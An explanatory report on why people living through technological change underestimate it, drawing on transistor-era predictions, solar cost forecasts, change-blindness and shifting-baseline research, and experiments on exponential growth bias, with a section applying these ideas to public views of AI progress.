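# Why People Underestimate Technological Transformations While Living Through Them, and How to Correct for It

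## What it means to underestimate a technology

People underestimate a technology when, while it is still spreading, they expect it to do less, improve more slowly, have fewer uses or change society less than it eventually does. The telephone, the radio and the computer are well-known examples, and forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) now have to ask whether they are making the same mistake. In this report, "contemporaries" are people who lived through a technology's spread without knowing how it would end.

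The transistor, the tiny amplifier and switch that engineers use to build every modern computer, is one of the most quoted cases of an underestimated technology. Physicists at Bell Telephone Laboratories got one working on 16 December 1947, and the company showed it to the press on 30 June 1948. According to the Linda Hall Library's *The Transistor* (2022), the next day's New York Times gave it a handful of paragraphs on page 46, in a column called "The News of Radio". The economist Nathan Rosenberg adds in *Uncertainty and Technological Change* that the newspaper suggested it might lead to better hearing aids for the deaf, "but nothing more".

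Other contemporaries were more enthusiastic. In Time's *Little Brain Cell*, published that July, the magazine's reporter expected the first practical use to be amplifying telephone calls. In *The Transistor* (1948), two contributors to the trade magazine Electronics called the device "destined to have far-reaching effects" on their field. They listed hearing aids, personal radios and large computers as likely uses. Computers would benefit because parts that need no heater can sit close together without overheating. In QST's *The "Transistor"* (1948), a writer for radio amateurs ranked telephone amplifiers and large computers ahead of hearing aids. The first consumer product to use transistors was a hearing aid, the Sonotone 1010 of 1952. A reporter who foresaw only hearing aids would have been right about the years up to 1952 but badly wrong about the decades after.

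So the claim that contemporaries underestimated the transistor is too loose to test. Which contemporaries, and what did they get wrong?

### Four things a contemporary can get wrong

The most obvious way to underestimate a technology is to underestimate what it will be able to do. In 1940 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences considered whether a gas turbine could power an aircraft. It judged the idea impractical because it estimated that a turbine would weigh 15 pounds per horsepower, while piston engines weighed little more than one. Rosenberg writes that within a year the British had a turbine running at 0.4 pounds per horsepower, which means the committee's estimate was wrong by a factor of nearly 40. Enthusiasts make this error too. In his editorial *The Amazing Transistor*, the magazine editor Oliver Reed (1952) wrote that the newest type of transistor might "revolutionize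 the entire electronics industry" and expected it to completely replace vacuum tubes in computers. Yet he ended by calling it "highly improbable" that the transistor would eventually replace the vacuum tube.

People living through a technological change can also foresee its direction but get its speed wrong. Way, Ives and colleagues (2022), in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, reviewed 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of installing solar power would fall between 2010 and 2020. The average was 2.6% a year and none reached 6%, but the actual fall was 15% a year. Over the decade, the average projection implied a fall of about 23%, while costs actually fell by about 80%. But the modellers call their figures projections to signal that they do not intend them as forecasts, and all 2,905 came from nine teams estimating the same quantity, so they are closer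 to one large error than to thousands of separate ones. Meng, Way and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts for the energy transition*, compared both experts' estimates and statistical models with 2019 costs, and found that every method had underestimated progress in almost all the technologies they studied.

People can also misjudge what a technology will be used for. In his 1878 article *The Phonograph and Its Future*, Thomas Edison described a machine that could already play back newspaper columns clearly enough for his assistants to follow every word. He was designing the standard model around letter-writing and other dictation, which he called the phonograph's "main utility". He had no doubt that people would also use it for music, but he ranked music too low, giving it a short paragraph below letters, books and schooling.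 Some of his other predictions were far too bold. He thought businessmen would find it worth moving half a mile apart to negotiate by telephone, with a phonograph recording every word.

The last error is underestimating how much the technology will change life and the economy. Rosenberg writes that before 1950, the prevailing view was that a few computers could probably satisfy the whole world's demand. He does not think this was stupid, because the first electronic digital computer, the ENIAC, had 18,000 vacuum tubes and filled a room more than 100 feet long, and there was little market for ENIACs. People did not foresee how quickly computers would become far smaller, cheaper and more reliable, so they also underestimated how much computers would change the economy.

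These errors do not always occur together. Concorde, the supersonic airliner, flew superbly but cost British and French taxpayers the equivalent of several billion dollars. Anyone who had judged its capabilities correctly and inferred its importance from them alone would have overestimated its importance.

Economic effects are hardest to judge for a general-purpose technology, one that people use across most of the economy and that prompts many further inventions. Electricity and computing are the usual examples. British inventors built the steam engine, another general-purpose technology, to pump water out of mines, and for a long time people saw it only as a pump. Improved versions later powered textile mills and ironworks, then railways and ships, and eventually electric generators.

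Each of those moves was a qualitative shift, a change in what a technology can do or what people use it for. The locomotive was such a shift, while a better mine pump was an ordinary improvement. The distinction blurs in practice because enough ordinary improvement can cause a qualitative shift. To move from laboratories into department stores, computers had to become much cheaper and more dependable, but they didn't need a new principle of calculation.

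### Noticing, predicting and acting

Writers on this subject often treat three different tasks as one: noticing a change that has already happened, predicting a change that has not, and acting on what one has noticed or predicted. A person or an organisation can succeed at any of these while failing at the others.

Japanese newspapers offer a case of slow noticing. The Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *Cold Reaction by Newspapers toward Big Invention* describes a detailed survey of the Asahi Shimbun, a leading daily, in which Naomichi Nitta found no article on the transistor in 1948 or 1949. A keyword search for "semiconductor" turned up nothing before May 1953. By then American firms had been able to buy licences to make transistors for two years, and the Sonotone was on sale. No foresight was necessary to report any of this. (A newspaper's silence is weak evidence about what its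 readers knew, of course, and Japan in 1948 had other things to worry about.)

The two writers for Electronics, by contrast, were making a forecast about a laboratory device that delivered 25 milliwatts, produced more noise than a vacuum tube and had no settled price. They argued, correctly, that transistors should end up cheaper than comparable tubes, reasoning that transistors were simpler and that creating the vacuum was the hardest step in making a tube.

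People's actions do not always show whether they underestimated a technology. Rosenberg recounts that Western Union, the telegraph company, turned down the chance to buy Alexander Graham Bell's telephone patent for $100,000. Its managers may have thought little of the telephone, or they may have seen its promise and preferred to protect their telegraph business. People can also act well without a good forecast. When Bell Labs announced the transistor, the chief engineer of GSI, the company that later became Texas Instruments, wrote at once to ask for technical data and samples (Burgess 2011). Texas Instruments began selling the first silicon transistors in 1954. Writing the letter took almost no effort, and it would have been sensible even if he had rated the transistor's chances at one in ten.

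Psychologists use the word debiasing for any training, procedure or display meant to reduce a known error of judgement, and the right kind depends on whether people fail to notice a change, predict it or act on it. Someone who has not noticed a change needs to see the old situation next to the new one. Someone who predicts poorly needs to practise making forecasts with numbers and dates and finding out afterwards how accurate they were. An organisation that notices and predicts well but does nothing needs rules it has agreed in advance, somebody with the authority to apply them, and cheap first steps. A course in forecasting will not help a company whose managers already believe the forecast but leave the budget unchanged.

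### Why a dated prediction is better evidence than a memory

Hindsight bias is the tendency to think, once an outcome is known, that it was more predictable than it was. It distorts the study of underestimation because people who lived through a change may remember having seen it coming, and later readers may find it absurd that anyone did not. Rosenberg, who collects failed predictions, warns that laughing at earlier generations for missing what seems obvious today would be "a mistaken conceit".

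A prediction written down at the time avoids some of these problems. Its wording stays the same, its date shows roughly what the writer could have known, and other people can check it.

The transistor anecdote itself shows what happens without that check. Rosenberg, writing almost half a century later, dates the Times item to December 1947, the month of the first successful test, but it appeared the following July. His remark about hearing aids is also doubtful. The IT History Society quotes the item's opening sentence, which mentions "several applications in radio". The Semiconductor History Museum of Japan also mentions only radio, and Burgess says the newspaper reported uses in radio, telephone and television. None of the three mentions hearing aids. The small item on page 46 is real, but the hearing-aid detail, which makes the anecdote funny, may be a later addition.

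According to PBS's *The Big Announcement* (1999), Bell's press conference was long and technical, and its speakers said little about future applications beyond explaining that the transistor could probably replace the vacuum tube. A reporter who wrote a paragraph about radio parts was passing on roughly what he had heard, so it is a little unfair to judge him as if he had made a forecast.

Even a dated statement can be too vague to score. In 1948 a Bell spokesman said the transistor "may have far-reaching significance", according to the Computer History Museum's *Invention of the Point-Contact Transistor*. Because he said "may", he could not be proved wrong. Reed's "eventually" is also impossible to score because it sets no deadline. Numerical forecasts are better because readers can see how far opinion has moved without relying on memory. The US National Renewable Energy Laboratory has published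 cost projections to 2050 every year since at least 2015. According to pv magazine, its projected 2050 cost of solar electricity fell from $91 per megawatt-hour in the 2015 edition to $21 in the 2024 edition.

A median forecast is the value that a forecaster thinks the outcome is equally likely to exceed or fall short of. If someone's median for the price of a battery in 2030 is $60, a price of $50 does not show that the forecast was bad, because half of all outcomes should fall on that side. Repeated misses in one direction are stronger evidence that a set of forecasts was too low or too high. If a forecaster gave sound medians for ten unrelated quantities, all ten outcomes would be higher only about once in a thousand tries (ten halves multiplied together). The quantities must be unrelated for this calculation to hold, because technologies that share suppliers, customers or a boom tend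 to depart from forecasts together.

A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen about as often as the stated probabilities imply, so that about 70% of the events given a 70% chance occur. Way and colleagues describe a test of this for technology costs. Researchers made about 6,000 forecasts for 50 technologies, from successive past dates and up to 20 years ahead, using only the data available on each date. The errors were about as large as the method had predicted. Testing on history is easier than forecasting live, but it measures error across many cases, which looking at a single famous blunder cannot do. Even well-calibrated forecasters are sometimes badly surprised, and the transistor could have been one of those occasions.

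### Five rival explanations

Suppose the pattern is real, at least in part. There are five main explanations of it, and each points to a different correction.

People may adapt to each small improvement and so fail to notice how much has changed in total. If so, comparing this year's technology with that of ten years ago would make the change visible again. Alternatively, people may see the change but project it forward too cautiously, especially when growth compounds, in which case their judgement needs retraining. Rosenberg attributes much of the difficulty to the technologies themselves, which arrive in primitive form and depend on other inventions that do not yet exist, so nobody could have known how they would be used. If he is right, forecasters would do better to watch what people are starting to use a technology for.

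Another possibility is that the effects really did arrive late, because factories and offices had to reorganise before they could benefit. In that case, contemporaries who saw little change described their own years accurately, and the correction is to expect nothing in the statistics until organisations have adapted. The last explanation is that people looking back know the outcome and remember the famous wrong predictions better than the dull correct ones, which would make the pattern of underestimation look stronger than it was. Better records would help correct for this.

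Applying all five corrections would be a mistake because some of them conflict. Teaching forecasters to extrapolate more boldly will make their forecasts worse if their reputation for caution comes from a few badly chosen quotations. Waiting for organisations to adapt is poor advice if the change has already happened and people have stopped noticing it.

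## The view that people adapt to gradual change and stop noticing it

If people adapt to a technology as it improves, they compare each year's version only with the last. Each comparison may be accurate, but people don't add up the changes. Writers often illustrate this with a frog that sits in slowly heating water until the water boils. The climate news site Grist points out that real frogs jump out when the water gets dangerously hot.

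This view holds that people can look straight at a gradual change and miss it, and that their sense of what is normal shifts with it. Psychologists have tested the first claim, about attention, in laboratories. Most of the evidence for the second, about memory, comes from studies of fishing grounds, farms and the weather.

### Missing a change in full view

Change blindness is the failure to notice a visible change in a scene. In the standard demonstration, Rensink, O'Regan and Clark (1997), in *To See or Not to See*, alternated a photograph with an altered copy, showing a grey blank for 80 milliseconds between pictures. An object might vanish, move or change colour. Ten volunteers pressed a key when they saw what was changing, then described it. When the change affected something that people describing the scene had not mentioned, such as a railing in the background, the volunteers needed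 an average of 17.1 alternations, or 10.9 seconds, to find it. For some pictures they needed more than 80 alternations. They found changes to things people had mentioned in an average of 7.3 alternations, even though those changes covered a smaller area. Without the blanks, the average for all changes was 1.4 alternations, or less than a second.

The blank hides the flash of movement that would normally draw the eye to the change. Volunteers found the changed object much faster when they were first shown a word naming it, so they had been able to see the object but had not been attending to it.

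The effect also occurs outside the laboratory. On the Cornell University campus, a man with a map stopped pedestrians to ask for directions. Two people then carried a door between him and the pedestrian, and while the door hid him, another man took his place. In their review *Change Blindness*, Simons and Ambinder (2005) report that about half of the pedestrians carried on giving directions without noticing. The seven of fifteen who did notice were all students of about the same age as the two men. When the men dressed as construction workers, only four of twelve students noticed. One who did not explained that she had simply seen a construction worker.

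A blank screen or a passing door interrupts the view, though, whereas people see technology change without interruption. *Change blindness in the absence of a visual disruption* (Simons, Franconeri and Reimer, 2000) tested changes that happened in full view. The researchers made pairs of photographs that differed in one respect, such as a house with and without a chimney, and dissolved one picture into the other over 12 seconds. The volunteers knew that something was changing, and their only task was to find it and click on it. A second group saw the first picture, a quarter-second blank and then the second picture. A third group saw a single picture from each pair and guessed what might change. To check that the changes were large enough to see, the researchers showed nine other people one picture instantly replacing the other.

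| How the change happened | Objects appearing or disappearing: share located | Colour changes: share located |
|---|---|---|
| Instantly, with no blank | 97% | 92% |
| Gradually, over 12 seconds | 64% | 31% |
| Suddenly, behind a brief blank | 57% | 41% |
| Not shown; people guessed | 16% | 20% |

People who watched the whole change had no clear advantage over people who saw only the start and the end. The gap between 64% and 57% could easily be chance. With colours the watchers did worse, although the difference was only just statistically significant and each group had 12 people. Some of the correct clicks were luck. If watchers who saw nothing guessed as well as the guessing group, they saw only about 14% of the colour changes. Larger changes were no easier to find than smaller ones, which counts against the assumption that a big enough transformation must attract attention.

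Simons and colleagues speculate that the watchers made no effort to memorise the starting picture because they trusted a visible change to draw their attention. People who expected a blank knew they would have to remember it. One volunteer in a pilot study worked this out for herself, so she studied the picture at the beginning, shut her eyes and opened them at the end. Someone who ignores a field for two years and then returns to it does much the same.

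People also overestimate their ability to notice changes. According to Verywell Mind, 83% of people who were told about the changes in a short film predicted that they would have noticed them, but only 11% of the film's original viewers had. *Differential Effects of Experience and Information Cues on Metacognitive Judgments* suggests that experience doesn't correct this mistake because people rarely learn about the changes they missed, whereas they discover that they have forgotten something when they try to remember it. But in *Metacognitive monitoring and control in visual change detection*, volunteers who were already looking for changes caught about three quarters of them, and their confidence generally matched their accuracy. People seem to be overconfident mainly when predicting whether they would notice changes they aren't expecting.

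Simons and Ambinder caution that people who miss a change have not necessarily forgotten the earlier scene. In some experiments, people who had missed a change could still pick out both the old object and the new one at better than chance levels, so they had kept some record of both but had not compared them. If slower changes work the same way, people may not need much help remembering the past, only a reason to compare it with the present.

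### When the standard of normal moves

Over the years, people's sense of what is normal can also shift with recent experience, so that they do not see the total change. The fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly introduced the term "shifting baseline" for this in 1995. He argued that each generation of fisheries scientists treated the fish stocks at the start of its own career as the natural state and measured decline only from there.

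Fishers at Arraial do Cabo in Brazil fit his description. *Local Ecological Knowledge and Scientific Data Reveal Overexploitation by Multigear Artisanal Fisheries* reports that 73% of the older beach-seine fishers recognised one shark species as overexploited, while beginners believed it was naturally rare there.

Soga and Gaston (2024), in *Global synthesis indicates widespread occurrence of shifting baseline syndrome*, reviewed 73 studies from 30 countries that compared how people of different ages or with different amounts of experience perceived their environment. Of the 77 measures in these studies, 64 showed a clear difference between the groups, and in 55 of those, older people had the higher standard or perceived more change. The pattern was strongest for depleted resources such as fish (22 of 23) and weaker for climate (24 of 31). In one Alaskan study, the share of people who thought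 their water had deteriorated was more than 70% lower among younger generations than among older ones.

The evidence is weaker than the count suggests. Soga and Gaston recorded only the direction of each result, regardless of its size or statistical significance, and the studies averaged 2 out of 5 on a quality scale. Only half considered any other factor, such as gender, that might explain the difference between age groups. Soga and Gaston also suspect that some fisheries researchers who found no generation gap did not publish. *Evidence of the shifting baseline syndrome in ethnobotanical research*, a review of 84 articles about people's knowledge of plants, found some sign of shifting baselines in 54% of them, but the sign was usually an anecdote.

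A more basic problem with using these studies to explain why people miss a transformation they are living through is that the older people surveyed had noticed the change. Even if everyone had a perfect memory, a sixty-year-old fisher would report more decline than a twenty-year-old, because he has seen more of it. The surveys mostly capture knowledge disappearing as one generation replaces another. That takes decades, and the adults now judging AI are largely the same people who used computers before chatbots existed. A shifting baseline can explain their judgements only if it shifts within one person's life, over a few years.

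Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019) come closest to showing that people adapt to gradual change and stop noticing it. In *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, they compared more than two billion social media posts with local temperatures across the continental United States. They found that unusual temperatures stopped prompting people to mention the weather fairly quickly. People judged the weather against recent years rather than the longer record, and Grist puts the window at the past two to eight years.

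Comparing each year with only the last few hides a steady trend. If winters warm by the same amount every year and somebody compares each one with the average of the previous five, every winter will be three years' warming above "normal", however long the trend lasts. Winters in Princeton, New Jersey, have warmed by about 4 degrees Fahrenheit since 1970, or roughly 0.07 of a degree a year. A resident using that five-year standard would find each winter about a fifth of a degree warmer than usual and would never notice the full 4 degrees. *Decoding climate anomalies* (2026) gives the example of the August 2003 heatwave, which looks extreme against a 30-year average. Most officials would probably not call it extreme against the average for 2018 to 2022, when conditions were hot and dry.

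By the same arithmetic, a moving baseline hides steady progress much better than it hides acceleration. If the trend speeds up, the gap between this year and the recent past widens, so even somebody with a short memory has something to notice. This doesn't hold for someone who thinks in percentages, because a quantity that doubles every year is always about five times its average over the previous five years.

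Moore and colleagues also may not have measured whether people noticed the change. People posted less about unusual temperatures as they became familiar, but the mood of their posts didn't recover. In Kerlin's *Tweets Tell Scientists How Quickly We Normalize Unusual Weather*, Moore says that extreme temperatures "still make people miserable, but they stop talking about it". People may know that it is hot and see no point in telling anyone. Similarly, few people post about having electric light, but they would notice at once if it failed. A lack of posts suggests that people don't find something worth mentioning, which matters for newspapers and politics, but it is poor evidence of what they know.

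People's categories can shift in a similar way. Levari and colleagues (2018) showed volunteers a long series of dots ranging from blue to purple. As blue dots became rare, the volunteers began to call dots blue that they had earlier called purple, even when they were warned about the shift or paid to resist it. Rarity can also have the opposite effect. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, a study of how well people tell cancerous blood cells from normal ones, notes that observers typically become more reluctant to report a target when it is rare. Which effect occurs depends partly on whether people learn after each judgement if they were right.

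### A lake that freezes or doesn't

If people stop noticing gradual change because they adapt to it, presenting the same change differently might correct the problem. Liu, Snell and colleagues (2025) tested one alternative in *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change*. The idea came from Lake Carnegie in Princeton, where residents used to skate every winter. Grace Liu, then an undergraduate, traced the decline of skating there through interviews and newspaper archives. According to the team's own account, *Informing the Boiling Frog*, they began to wonder whether people who were unmoved by a temperature chart would respond to a yes-or-no fact, such as whether a lake froze.

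SciComm Bites' *Graphs that make the frog jump* describes an experiment in which volunteers in the United States read about a fictional town with cold winters and a tradition of skating on the local lake. Half then saw a graph of the town's average winter temperature from 1939 to 2019, and half saw a graph of whether the lake had frozen each winter over the same period. The researchers generated the two sets of data to have equally strong trends over time. Everyone then rated, from 1 to 10, how much climate change had affected the town.

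The lake group rated the impact at 7.5 on average, and the temperature group rated it at 6.6. With real records from five lakes in the northern hemisphere, the averages were 7.8 and 6.7. The main experiments involved 799 people and found a moderate difference, with a Cohen's d of 0.40 (95% confidence interval 0.26 to 0.54). Cohen's d divides the gap between two averages by the usual spread of individual answers. At 0.40, a random member of the lake group would rate the impact higher than a random member of the temperature group about 61% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect. According to Grist, the difference persisted even when the researchers drew a trend line through the temperatures. The lake group also thought the temperature had risen more, although their graph showed no temperatures.

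To find the reason, Liu and colleagues ran a follow-up in which they asked 398 people whether the pattern clearly changed at some point, and in which year the biggest shift came. Of those who saw the lake record, 73% said it did, compared with 56% of those who saw temperatures, and the lake group's answers clustered more tightly around particular years. In both groups, people who saw a clear change rated the impact of climate change higher than those who did not. The researchers call the effect an "illusion" of sudden shifts, because the underlying change was gradual.

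Suppose the chance of a freeze falls from 90% to 10% over eighty years, by one percentage point a year. A record that marks each winter "frozen" or "not frozen" will show mostly "frozen" in the early years, mostly "not frozen" in the late ones, and a mix in between. The decline is steady, but readers can easily mistake a year in the middle for the point when everything changed.

Both charts contain the same trend, so Rachit Dubey, one of the researchers, was fair to tell Grist, "We are not hoodwinking people." But that doesn't show that the lake chart makes viewers' beliefs more accurate. Nobody knows whether 7.5 or 6.6 is nearer the truth, because the impact of climate change on an imaginary town has no correct score out of ten. The question about a break does have a correct answer, and the lake chart led more people to get it wrong.

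The lake chart is also arguably more relevant than the temperature chart, because ice either holds a skater or it doesn't, and the town did lose whole winters of skating. Jennifer Marlon, who researches climate communication at Yale, told Grist that yes-or-no displays can convey urgency but usually lose some of the detail in the data. The pattern they show can also reverse. Science News' *Cold hard truths on climate change* reports that Lake Champlain, which used to freeze every winter, froze in 2026 for the first time in seven years. A reader who had taken the previous winters as proof of a permanent change would have been surprised.

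Such a display helps people who are used to a slow change see how large the total change has become. But it is a bad way to date a qualitative shift, because it can show a convincing turning point when the data contain none. Tracking a technology with a list of tasks it can and cannot do is likely to have the same side effect.

### How the argument applies to AI

People who think the public has adapted to AI often cite its changing definition. The computer scientist Larry Tesler is usually credited with saying that intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet. Chess is the familiar example. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), Douglas Hofstadter speculated that a program able to beat anyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent. IBM's Deep Blue, which could only play chess, beat the world champion in 1997, and people stopped treating chess as a test of intelligence.

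That could be a baseline shifting, but it could just as well be people learning something. Hofstadter had made a claim about what chess requires, and Deep Blue showed that it was false, so dropping chess from the definition was the right response. To tell the two apart, one would need to know what people had said beforehand would impress them, and why. If they named a task because they thought it needed general ability, and a narrow program did it by brute calculation, they had good reason to change their minds. If a general system did it in the way they had in mind and they still raised their standard, adaptation is the better explanation.

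The experiments suggest two other ways in which people might misjudge AI, though neither has been tested on it. The student who registered only "a construction worker" did not notice when another man took his place, and a user who thinks of a system as "a chatbot" may be slow to notice when the system behind the same text box can do much more. The blue-dot experiment suggests that as a system's mistakes become rarer, users may begin to count smaller slips as mistakes, so the system seems to fail about as often as before. This effect should be weaker where users quickly learn whether their judgement was right, as programmers do when they run the code.

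In *Why AI Progress Is Increasingly Invisible*, a January 2025 essay for Time, the journalist Garrison Lovely argued instead that models were improving fastest in places where most people never looked. In June 2023 the best model barely beat chance on a set of very hard science questions, and by September 2024 OpenAI's o1 had outscored human experts. On a test of fixing real bugs in open-source software, the top score rose from 4.4% to about 72% in a year. Meanwhile, ordinary users still saw chatbots fail to count the letters in "strawberry", and just as OpenAI announced its next model, o3, several large news organisations ran stories suggesting that progress was slowing.

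Lovely had shared these doubts. In a companion post, *Is AI Hitting a Wall or Moving Faster Than Ever?*, Lovely recalls writing the previous June that there had been only marginal improvement since GPT-4, and says that this now looked wrong. The claim may have been more reasonable at the time, since o1 came out three months later. The essay also overstated progress by citing a study reporting that scientists using AI discovered 44% more materials. MIT later concluded that the paper should be withdrawn from public discourse, and Lovely added a correction in May 2025.

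This argument is more about exposure than adaptation. Somebody who never asks a model a graduate-level chemistry question hasn't got used to its improvement at chemistry, because they haven't seen it. They are more like the people who missed the railing in the background of the photograph because nothing made them look there. Experts notice more in their own fields. Simons and Ambinder cite a study in which people who knew American football spotted meaningful changes in football scenes more readily than people who knew nothing about it. If that carries over, chemists and programmers should have noticed the improvement in their own fields before the public did, and showing people old outputs would do little for those who never saw the new ones.

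*The AI expectations gap*, published in October 2026 by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, is a useful check on both ideas. Anthropic surveyed its own staff and a sample of US adults in August, and the two groups largely agreed on what AI could already do. If the public had stopped noticing AI's abilities, or had never seen them, their view should have lagged behind that of the people who build it. The two groups disagreed about what comes next. Among the staff who responded, 91% expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the adults.

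The public does not seem to see AI as ordinary either. In a late 2025 survey of nearly 52,000 Americans, Anthropic (2026) found that 64% feared AI would cause job losses, the most common fear in every state.

The gap between the two groups' forecasts for 2030 does not prove that the public is underestimating AI. Anthropic's staff know more about the technology, but they also chose to work on it and have a financial interest in its success, and the forecasts can't be checked until 2030. The surveys also don't rule out one version of the adaptation argument. The groups agreed about how capable AI was in August 2026, but neither had to say how quickly it had reached that level. A person could describe today's models correctly, misremember those of 2023 as nearly as good, and so expect little progress in the next four years. The surveys would show that memory error only as a cautious forecast.

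### From seconds and fish stocks to technology

Simons and colleagues showed that people can miss a change that takes 12 seconds, even while looking at it. A technology takes years or decades to spread. In that time people travel, read, buy replacements and argue about whether things are getting better, so they have thousands of chances to compare the old with the new. The change-blindness experiments don't show how often people fail to make that comparison when they have years to do it.

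The environmental studies cover the right length of time, but they mostly concern losses. When a fish disappears from a bay, a newcomer has only other people's stories to compare the bay with. Obsolete technology leaves traces in drawers, museums, manuals and dated reviews. New technology also tends to arrive with a name, a launch and a price, which makes it more like the instant swap that nearly everyone saw than the slow dissolve. This is less true of software that its makers update without telling anyone, so the theory may fit AI better than it fit the telephone.

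People may notice slow losses more than the frog story suggests. Liu told Grist that Princeton residents "definitely noticed" that they could get onto the lake less often, but didn't necessarily connect this with climate change. A chart of lake freezes would not have been news to them.

None of these researchers followed the same people's judgements of a technology over several years, and Soga and Gaston's 73 studies are all about the environment. Researchers could test adaptation directly by asking a fixed panel every year what AI can do on a list of tasks, then asking the same people after three years to recall what it could do at the start. If people adapt, their recollections should drift towards the present, and the change they report over the three years should be smaller than the sum of the yearly changes they reported. If they remember accurately and still forecast too little change,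 something other than adaptation is causing the underestimate.

Adaptation cannot fully explain why forecasters underestimated the fall in solar costs. They had dated records of past prices, so a shifting sense of normal could not have hidden the past from them, yet they still expected costs to fall much more slowly than they did.

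## The view that people extrapolate too cautiously

People living through a technological change may, like the solar forecasters, see it well enough but expect too little further change. They might know the growth rate but underestimate how quickly it compounds, or compound correctly from a rate that is too low. Most of the experiments concern compounding, but professional forecasters have computers to do the arithmetic, so they are more likely to get the rate wrong.

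### Adding when one should multiply

A quantity grows exponentially when it grows by the same percentage in every period. It then always takes the same time to double, and its future value is:

value = start × 2^(time ÷ doubling time)

Something that doubles every three days doubles ten times in thirty days, which multiplies it by 2^10, or 1,024. People guessing by eye tend to add the same amount every three days instead of doubling the total. The table shows an epidemic that starts with 974 cases and doubles every three days. Someone who extrapolates in a straight line sees 974 new cases in the first three days and expects 974 more every three days after that.

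| Day | Straight-line guess | True curve | Guess as a share of the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,948 | 1,948 | 100% |
| 6 | 2,922 | 3,896 | 75% |
| 12 | 4,870 | 15,584 | 31% |
| 21 | 7,792 | 124,672 | 6% |
| 30 | 10,714 | 997,376 | 1% |

The straight line is fairly accurate for the first week, which is part of the problem. *Microbial Primer* (2026), an introduction to how epidemics grow, illustrates this with an empty Olympic swimming pool. If someone puts in one drop of water and doubles the number of drops every ten seconds, the pool is about 1.5% full after five minutes and overflows after six.

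Exponential growth bias is the tendency to underestimate the future value of a quantity that grows by a constant percentage. Wagenaar and Sagaria (1975) seem to have published the first experiment on it. They gave people the start of a series, such as 3, 7, 20, 55, 148, and asked them to continue it by intuition. The fifth number after 148 should be about 22,000.

Two years later Timmers and Wagenaar, in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, summed up the result with a simple model. People multiplied by a constant factor, as they should, but the factor reflected only about 20% of the true exponent when they saw numbers and about 4% when they saw a graph. In this series each number is about 2.7 times the one before, and someone who takes in a fifth of the exponent behaves as if it were 1.2 times. That person's answer would be about 400. Adding the last increase, 93,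 five times over gives 613, so the typical guess could be more timid than a straight line. (The model has a second term for a general willingness to say large numbers, which would push the 400 up somewhat.)

In *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points*, Wagenaar and Timmers showed 128 psychology students exponential growth as a series of three, five or seven numbers. When the numbers covered the same five years, students who saw seven underestimated more, giving answers roughly a third as high as those of students who saw three. The researchers had predicted this because they thought people judge growth from the gaps between neighbouring numbers, and extra numbers make the gaps smaller. If that carries over to technology, somebody who follows every minor release should forecast less growth than somebody who checks every few years. Nobody seems to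 have tested this.

People extrapolated exponential change more accurately when it was presented as a falling series. When Timmers and Wagenaar gave 35 students series such as 22,026, 8,103, 2,981, 1,097, 403, the best quarter extrapolated correctly and the median student accounted for more than half of the exponent. They suggested, for example, describing population growth as square miles per person.

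Hamann (2022), in *On getting it right by being wrong*, argues that an influential early study of the bias, still heavily cited, is seriously flawed, and that its researchers underestimated exponential growth themselves. But many later experiments, including the Covid-19 ones below, have found the same basic result, so it doesn't depend on any single early paper.

Exponential growth bias also shows up in household finances. Stango and Zinman (2009), in *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance*, used surveys from the 1970s and 1980s that asked people to estimate the total cost of repaying a $1,000 purchase in twelve monthly instalments, and then the interest rate implied by that total. Someone who expects to repay $1,200 may well say 20%. The true rate is about 35%, because the borrower pays the debt down every month and so owes only about half of it on average. Households with more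 of this bias borrowed more and saved less, even after Stango and Zinman allowed for many other household characteristics. Levy and Tasoff (2015), in *Exponential-Growth Bias and Lifecycle Consumption*, note that these households also had lower net worth. A survey can't show that the bias caused the debts, but the loans and savings were real, and people had every reason to get them right.

### Which wordings and charts reduce the error

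*How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases* (Schonger and Sele, 2020) presented the epidemic in the table above to 459 students outside the sciences. The experiment took place in late March 2020, when Swiss schools and most shops were shut. Every student saw the same growth, described either as 26% a day or as a doubling every three days, and estimated either the number of cases after 30 days or the time until the country reached a million cases.

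| Growth described as | Question | Median answer | Correct answer | Share who underestimated growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26% a day | How many cases in 30 days? | 15,000 | about 1 million | 90% |
| Doubling every 3 days | How many cases in 30 days? | 256,000 | about 1 million | 67% |
| 26% a day | How long until 1 million? | 30 days | 30 days | 42% |
| Doubling every 3 days | How long until 1 million? | 30 days | 30 days | 21% |

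People did worst when given a daily percentage and a case count, the most common way of reporting an epidemic. Their median answer was 15,000, not far above the straight-line guess of 10,714. Asking "how long?" probably works because it lets people count doublings instead of multiplying. Going from a thousand to a million takes about ten doublings, which is about thirty days at three days each.

Knowing about the bias did little to prevent it. Among students who estimated case numbers, 83% of those who saw the percentage and 91% of those who saw the doubling time thought other people's answers were too low. Most of them had already given answers that were too low themselves.

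Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020), in *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, had more success with instructions. In their first study, Americans recalled the national case count for each of the previous five days. Their figures were too high for the early days and too low for the last two, so they underestimated the growth by 45.7%. They were misjudging the past, which is the kind of error that the surveys of AI's abilities could not rule out.

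In a second study, a three-sentence warning saying that cases were doubling every three days partly corrected the recalled curve. In the third study, participants learned the current number of cases and the doubling time, then estimated the number 15 days later. Half of them first made four intermediate estimates, three days apart. Their final figures were 173% higher than the others' (2.7 times as large), and they were also more supportive of social distancing. Earlier researchers had mostly found that instructions do little. Lammers and colleagues suspect that theirs worked because the subject was frightening and in the news every day, which isn't true of most technologies.

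The evidence on charts is more mixed. On a logarithmic scale, equal distances represent equal multiples, so steady doubling makes a straight line. *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* (2021), an experiment with 122 people during the pandemic, found that they underestimated growth most on ordinary scales and came much closer on logarithmic ones. But in *Is my visualization better than yours?* (2023), people overestimated growth on the logarithmic scale and misread the small marks between its labels. With an ordinary chart, they read present values with about 90% accuracy, but about 40% chose wrongly when asked to compare the future growth of two curves. Someone who wants readers to know both where a technology stands and where it is going may need to draw both charts.

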